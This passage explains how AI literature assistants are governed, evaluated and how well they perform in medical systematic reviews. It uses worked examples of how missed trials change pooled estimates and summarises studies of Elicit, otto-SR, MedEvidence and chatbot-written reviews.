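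Cochrane adopted its aims jointly with three similar organisations: the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, JBI, which covers health care, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, set out the common position. Reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods, and they remain responsible for the result. They must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements and report:

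- the tool's name, version and date of use
- its purpose and the steps of the review it affected
- the evidence that it works well enough for this review
- any financial or other interest in the tool
- its limitations and their likely effect

Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the tool's output. An entry for the vitamin C review might look like this (all details invented):

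```
Tool:         Elicit, systematic-review workflow
Date:         12 November 2026
Version:      underlying models not published
Purpose:      extra search after PubMed, Embase and CENTRAL
Query:        "Does vitamin C shorten the common cold?"
Results kept: first 500, full list in supplement 2
Validation:   found 9 of 12 trials the team already knew
Oversight:    two reviewers screened all 500 records
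Interests:    none
Limitations:  ranking not published, so nobody can repeat
              the search exactly
```

A careful team can fill in every line of a search report except the model version, which only the developer can supply. Reporting rules alone therefore cannot guarantee a complete report.

Flemyng and colleagues ask developers to publish how a tool works, its terms and conditions, its strengths and limitations, and full evaluations that describe the data behind them. They say reviewers should also look for evaluations by people with no stake in the product. The organisations can require reporting from their own authors but can only ask developers to cooperate.

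RAISE gives reviewers a list of questions to settle before using a tool. The questions Flemyng and Lenkewitz include in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* cover whether the team has recorded the model version and prompts, and whether performance can change over time. Based on the answers, reviewers proceed, proceed with mitigations, or do not proceed. Reasons not to proceed include a lack of published validation in a relevant context, performance claims based only on the developer's own tests, and a developer who doesn't answer questions. For Elicit's search, the 95% figure comes from Elicit and Pfizer employees, and the independent tests used older versions, so a team could reasonably use the tool only to supplement other searches.

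The guidance is less clear about searching than about later steps. Thomas and Hair list screening, data extraction and quality assessment as uses that a team must validate within its own review, while for translating a search query it is enough for a person to check the output. Neither list includes a tool that searches and ranks papers itself. The joint position's examples of AI judgements start with study eligibility and don't mention searching either. A tool that returns the top 500 papers in effect excludes every paper ranked below them, so it makes sense to validate it like a screening tool.

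### How well evaluations report what they did

Reviewers can follow this advice only if published tests describe their methods. In a June 2026 study, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues checked 229 evaluations containing 440 tasks. They searched nine databases up to 1 December 2025 and covered all the main steps of a review, including screening and data extraction.

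Reporting items scored an average of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Details of the model averaged 0.30 and information about a protocol 0.12. Readers need this information to repeat a test or to see whether its plan changed.

The most striking gap concerns locking the test set, which means setting the test papers aside before anyone adjusts the prompt. Skipping this step tends to inflate the score, as it probably did in some of the screening tests described earlier. Evaluations reported locking the test set for only one of 440 tasks. Some testers may have locked theirs without reporting it, but readers can't tell which.

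The evaluators claimed that the model was ready for practical use in 47.5% of the tasks, and they qualified 93.3% of those claims. Lai and colleagues rated 60.6% of their assessments of methodological quality as low risk. A study can do well on most points of such a checklist and still lack the one safeguard that keeps its main result from being inflated.

### The delay between test and publication

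Even a well-reported test describes a product that may no longer exist. The table counts the delay from the last day of testing.

| Test | Tested | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard and colleagues | April 2023 | March 2025 | 23 months |
| Ettien and colleagues | August–September 2024 | October 2026 | 24 months |
| Lau and Golder | February–March 2025 | September 2025 | 6 months |
| Di Febo and colleagues | August 2025–January 2026 | July 2026 | 6 months |

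Elicit had just launched its systematic-review product when the study by Bernard and colleagues appeared. Lau and Golder later tested that product, and their results came out a month before Elicit added keyword search. The two studies tested Elicit on different reviews, so the higher recall in the later one doesn't prove that Elicit had improved.

Overviews add a second delay. Klerings reports an average recall of 4% to 14% for reference lists from ChatGPT and 19.6% to 43.5% for Elicit and Consensus. These figures come from tests completed by August 2025, some of them on models from 2023, so a reader in late 2026 is seeing results that are more than a year old.

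A test stays useful for longer if others can rerun it. Ettien and colleagues put their data online and printed both requests in full, so another group could send the same requests to current tools and measure how much fabrication and consistency have changed since 2024.

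## Effects of missed studies on a review's conclusions

Some studies influence a review's result much more than others, so reviewers can reach the right answer about a treatment when a search misses a third of the studies, or the wrong answer when it misses one trial. Recall doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every study equally.

### A pooled estimate from five trials

When trials are similar enough, reviewers combine their results into a pooled estimate, an average that gives more weight to more precise trials, usually the larger ones. Suppose five trials measured how much vitamin C shortens a cold (all numbers invented).

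| Trial | Participants | Days by which vitamin C shortened the cold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.1 |
| B | 400 | 0.8 |
| C | 200 | −0.2 (colds lasted longer) |
| D | 100 | 0.3 |
| E | 100 | 0.3 |

If the length of colds varies equally in all five trials, each trial's weight is proportional to its number of participants:

```
pooled estimate = sum of (participants × effect) / all participants
                = (80 + 320 − 40 + 30 + 30) / 1,600
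                = 0.26 days
```

With a standard deviation of three days, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.56 days. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, and the reviewers would report no clear benefit. The next table repeats the calculation with some trials missing.

| Missing trials | Recall | Pooled estimate | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
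|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.26 days | −0.03 to 0.56 | No |
| D and E, both small | 60% | 0.26 days | −0.06 to 0.57 | No |
| A, the largest | 80% | 0.43 days | 0.01 to 0.84 | Yes |
| C, the contrary one | 80% | 0.33 days | 0.01 to 0.64 | Yes |
| B, the most favourable | 80% | 0.08 days | −0.26 to 0.42 | No |

The search with 60% recall gives the same answer as the full set of trials, but two of the searches with 80% recall would lead reviewers to report that vitamin C works. The example is deliberately close to the threshold of significance. If all five trials had found that vitamin C shortened colds by a full day, missing any one of them would hardly affect the conclusion.

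### Studies missed for a reason

Missing a few trials at random makes a result less precise but doesn't shift it on average (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020, *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates*). A search that tends to miss a certain kind of trial can shift the result. For example, if it never finds trials in which colds lasted longer, the estimate will be too favourable however many other trials it finds.

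Searches are most likely to miss trials that are small, unpublished, not in English or outside the main databases. These trials may also have less favourable results because of publication bias. Ewald and colleagues note that even a thorough human search misses some of them.

Some literature assistants tend to return highly cited papers. This helps them find the large, famous trials, which have the most weight in a pooled estimate, but it may also bias them towards trials with positive results.

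### What happens when people search less

Researchers studied this problem before language models because many organisations publish rapid reviews, which save time by searching fewer sources or taking other shortcuts. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) simulated such shortcuts on 2,512 Cochrane reviews whose main outcome was an event, such as death or relapse. They removed the studies each shortcut would have missed and recalculated the pooled odds ratio, which compares the odds of the event with and without the treatment. The table is based on their counts.

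| Shortcut | Studies kept | Odds ratio changed by 20% or more, or no usable data left | Same statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only studies in PubMed | 89% | 11% | 93% |
| Only trials with at least 50 people | 77% | 19% | 87% |
| Only the last 20 years | 77% | 21% | 85% |
| Only trials with at least 100 people | 52% | 40% | 69% |
| Only the last 10 years | 46% | 48% | 62% |
| Only the largest trial | 16% | 45% | 81% |

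Results generally became less reliable as more studies were excluded, but the last row is an exception. Using only the largest trial discarded 84% of the studies, yet it preserved statistical significance more often than excluding trials with fewer than 100 people, which discarded 48%. One reason is that the reviews had a median of only four studies, many of them small, so the 100-person minimum left a quarter of the reviews with no studies. The largest trial was still a poor guide to the size of the effect, since its odds ratio differed from the pooled one by 30% or more in a third of the reviews.

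Marshall and colleagues point out that a rapid review that finds no studies is unlikely to mislead anyone, because the team will notice and search more widely. This safeguard is weaker with an assistant, which may answer from memory when it finds no studies.

Marshall and colleagues also compared the studies that a PubMed-only search would lose with those it would keep. The lost studies were more often at high or unclear risk of bias from the way they assigned patients to treatments (65% against 49%), so losing them could make a result more accurate. On average, the PubMed-only results were 1.6% more favourable to the treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* cites similar findings that leaving out unpublished studies and those not in English rarely changed results. Marshall and colleagues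 acknowledge that these averages could hide opposite biases in different specialties.

The PubMed figures are optimistic because the simulation assumes that a search finds every study in the database. Marshall and colleagues cite an analysis of 120 reviews in which MEDLINE contained 92.3% of the relevant articles, but the reviews' own searches found only 72.6%.

Ewald and colleagues avoided this assumption by rerunning the actual searches of 47 Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened forms, such as MEDLINE alone or Embase plus reference lists. Depending on the form, 34% to 79% of the pooled estimates were identical to the originals, and another 15% to 51% changed in value but kept the same direction and significance. In 6% to 13%, the effect reversed or there were no longer enough data to calculate it. Ewald and colleagues recommend searching at least two databases.

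This stability is partly due to the choice of reviews. Only 13 of the 47 original results were statistically significant, and removing trials from a result that isn't significant usually leaves it that way.

A review's conclusions also depend on harms, other outcomes and how much the reviewers trust the evidence. In an earlier part of the same project, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues therefore asked Cochrane authors whether they would change their conclusions if they had only the studies from a shortened search (*Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, 2018). According to Marshall and colleagues, the conclusions of 8% to 27% of the 60 reviews would probably have changed, depending on how the search was shortened. The most reliable shortened search still covered MEDLINE, Embase, CENTRAL and reference lists, so it saved little work.

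In a survey described by Marshall and colleagues, guideline developers and policymakers would accept a median 10% risk that a rapid review gives the wrong answer. The best rapid-review shortcuts come close to that limit, and most exceed it.

The effect of missed studies also depends on the topic. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* describes nine rapid reviews, three on each of three topics that Cochrane had already reviewed. All six on cancer reached the same conclusion as Cochrane, but only one of the three on public health did. The other two had too little information to reach any conclusion.

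These studies cover human searches that found most of the evidence, so their findings may not apply to literature assistants with much lower recall. Suppose an assistant has a 40% chance of finding each study, roughly Elicit's average recall in Lau and Golder's test, and finds or misses each one independently. If a review should include four studies, the assistant would find all four about 3% of the time and none 13% of the time. An assistant with 90% recall would find all four 66% of the time.

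### otto-SR and the studies that reviewers missed

Ewald, Marshall and their colleagues removed studies from finished reviews, whereas Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and his colleagues used language models to find eligible studies that the published reviews did not include. Their system, otto-SR, screens papers, extracts data and rates each study's risk of bias, but it does not search, so someone has to give it the records. Their June 2025 preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compares otto-SR with graduate-level researchers.

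| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible papers kept (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible papers rejected (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracted data correct | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The screening test used 32,357 records from five reviews, with the original reviewers' decisions as the answer key. In a May 2026 conference abstract with the same title, Cao describes the human comparison as "traditional dual human workflows". In the 2020 trial described earlier, pairs of people found 97.5% of the relevant studies, so the human researchers in Cao's test did poorly for a pair, and otto-SR did about as well as pairs have done elsewhere.

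The team then ran otto-SR on all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane database, which covered 146,276 records in total. The tool wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The recalculated results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost their significance in one.

Results changed in three of the 12 reviews, but this sample is too small to show how often that would happen (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%). The cause of the changes is also uncertain. Some of the 50 additional studies may be newer than the reviews, because the team was updating the reviews as well as reproducing them. Corrections to the extracted data may also have changed some results.

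Two people reviewed every discrepancy before the team calculated the final results. This checking was important because, if otto-SR accepted 2.1% of ineligible records, as in the screening test, it would have accepted about 3,000 ineligible papers along with the 114 eligible ones. Cao reports that otto-SR processed the whole issue in two days, which he equates to 12 years of human work, but it isn't clear whether the two days include the human checking.

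Klerings criticises otto-SR's developers for advertising "end-to-end evidence synthesis", because she found that the preprint covers only screening and data extraction. The preprint's original abstract, which Price (2025) reproduced on a library news site, describes a workflow "from initial search to analysis". Whether the system covers the search matters because otto-SR can't recover a study missing from the records it receives. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system had not been publicly released as of 2026, which makes independent testing difficult.

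### Conclusions from the right studies

An assistant can reach the wrong conclusion even when it has every relevant study. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Polzak, Lozano and colleagues tested this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or that the data were insufficient.

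The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the review on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched it on 60.4%. Random guessing would match it on about 20%. Models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer. Versions trained further on medical text did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

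DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack the scepticism that experts apply to weak studies. But the comparison is partly circular, because they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed with the review. A model that gives the right answer from each study separately will usually give the right answer from all of them together.

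Pooling may also explain the low score when no study agrees. Several small trials may each find no significant effect and still show one when reviewers pool them. A model that reads the trials without calculating a pooled estimate would miss this effect, even if it judged the quality of each trial well.

The models also had less information than the reviewers. Polzak and colleagues could supply the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and abstracts for the rest. They kept a question if studies with at least 75% of the weight in the pooled result reported usable numbers. But they used only reviews with 12 or fewer included articles, all in PubMed, which probably made the task easier.

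MetaSyn's systems had to find or select the studies themselves, and they scored 51% to 62% on the direction of the conclusion. The tests are too different to compare directly, but MedEvidence suggests that better searching alone would not solve the problem.

### A whole review written by chatbots

Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Human researchers are superior to large language models in writing a medical systematic review*, tested six chatbots on each stage of a review they had already published. The review covered a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer and included 18 studies. The researchers ran the tests on 23 February and 25 April 2025, using simple prompts to see what results a team without special training would get.

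In February, ChatGPT found the most studies (eight) but also invented ten. In April, Gemini 2.5 Pro with deep research found 13 of the review's 18 studies, a recall of 72%, and listed no incorrect papers. ChatGPT found nine, Grok found eight, and Claude could not search. Sollini and colleagues did not recalculate the review's pooled results from Gemini's 13 studies, so the test doesn't show whether missing the other five would have changed the review's conclusion.

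In the next stage, every chatbot received the correct 18 papers and had to fill in a table with 198 entries. DeepSeek did best in April, with 93% of entries correct, but it made no errors on only seven of the 18 papers. Claude's accuracy fell from 92% in February to 82% in April, although Sollini and colleagues list the same version both times. Grok couldn't be scored because it found the published review online and copied its table. Gemini also had web access, so the published review may have helped it in the search test.

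Finally, the chatbots wrote the article from the papers and the human reviewers' tables and figures. Most of the text was too short and left out required information. Claude wrote the best draft, but the raters judged each section only partly appropriate. Some of the raters had also written the original review, which may have made them favour it.

The researchers had spent about 50 hours finding and selecting the studies and 30 hours writing, while the chatbots took 30 minutes or less for each task. Data extraction took the researchers about four hours and the chatbots between 15 minutes and two hours.

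A single review can't show how chatbots would do on other topics. The result is most useful as a record of how chatbots performed with simple prompts in early 2025.

### Agreement with a review and the right answer

All these tests reward agreement with a published review, which may be out of date. One MedEvidence question asks whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drugs do. The answer in the key is "no difference", based on a 2015 Cochrane review. In 2017, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two new trials and a longer follow-up of an older one, all of which found fewer strokes after closure in selected patients. An assistant that found these studies and answered that closure was better would be marked wrong, even though it would give a doctor more current advice.

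Reviewers' mistakes can also change a review's conclusions. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses of the effects*, describe a study by Ford and colleagues of eight reviews on drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed a total of 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35. These errors changed whether four of the 16 pooled results were statistically significant.

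Hamilton and colleagues repeated parts of ten other reviews published in November 2020. Two researchers who hadn't seen the results chose the eligible studies from the full texts, extracted the data and calculated the main pooled estimate. Eight of the ten results differed from the original by more than 10%, either in the estimate or in the width of its confidence interval. Five still did after the team investigated the discrepancies and corrected its own mistakes. Only one result initially changed statistical significance, and this happened because the researchers had not been told about one of the review's eligibility rules. After the corrections, no result changed significance.

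People with the same papers thus reached nearly the same conclusions, even though their numbers often differed. By comparison, 62% agreement on MedEvidence looks weak, although agreeing on one of its five possible answers is harder than agreeing on the direction and significance of a result.

Unreliable trials raise the same problem. If the reviewers in the vitamin C example had included trial C and its data turned out to be invented, an assistant that missed the trial would give the better answer, but the test would still count that answer as an error.
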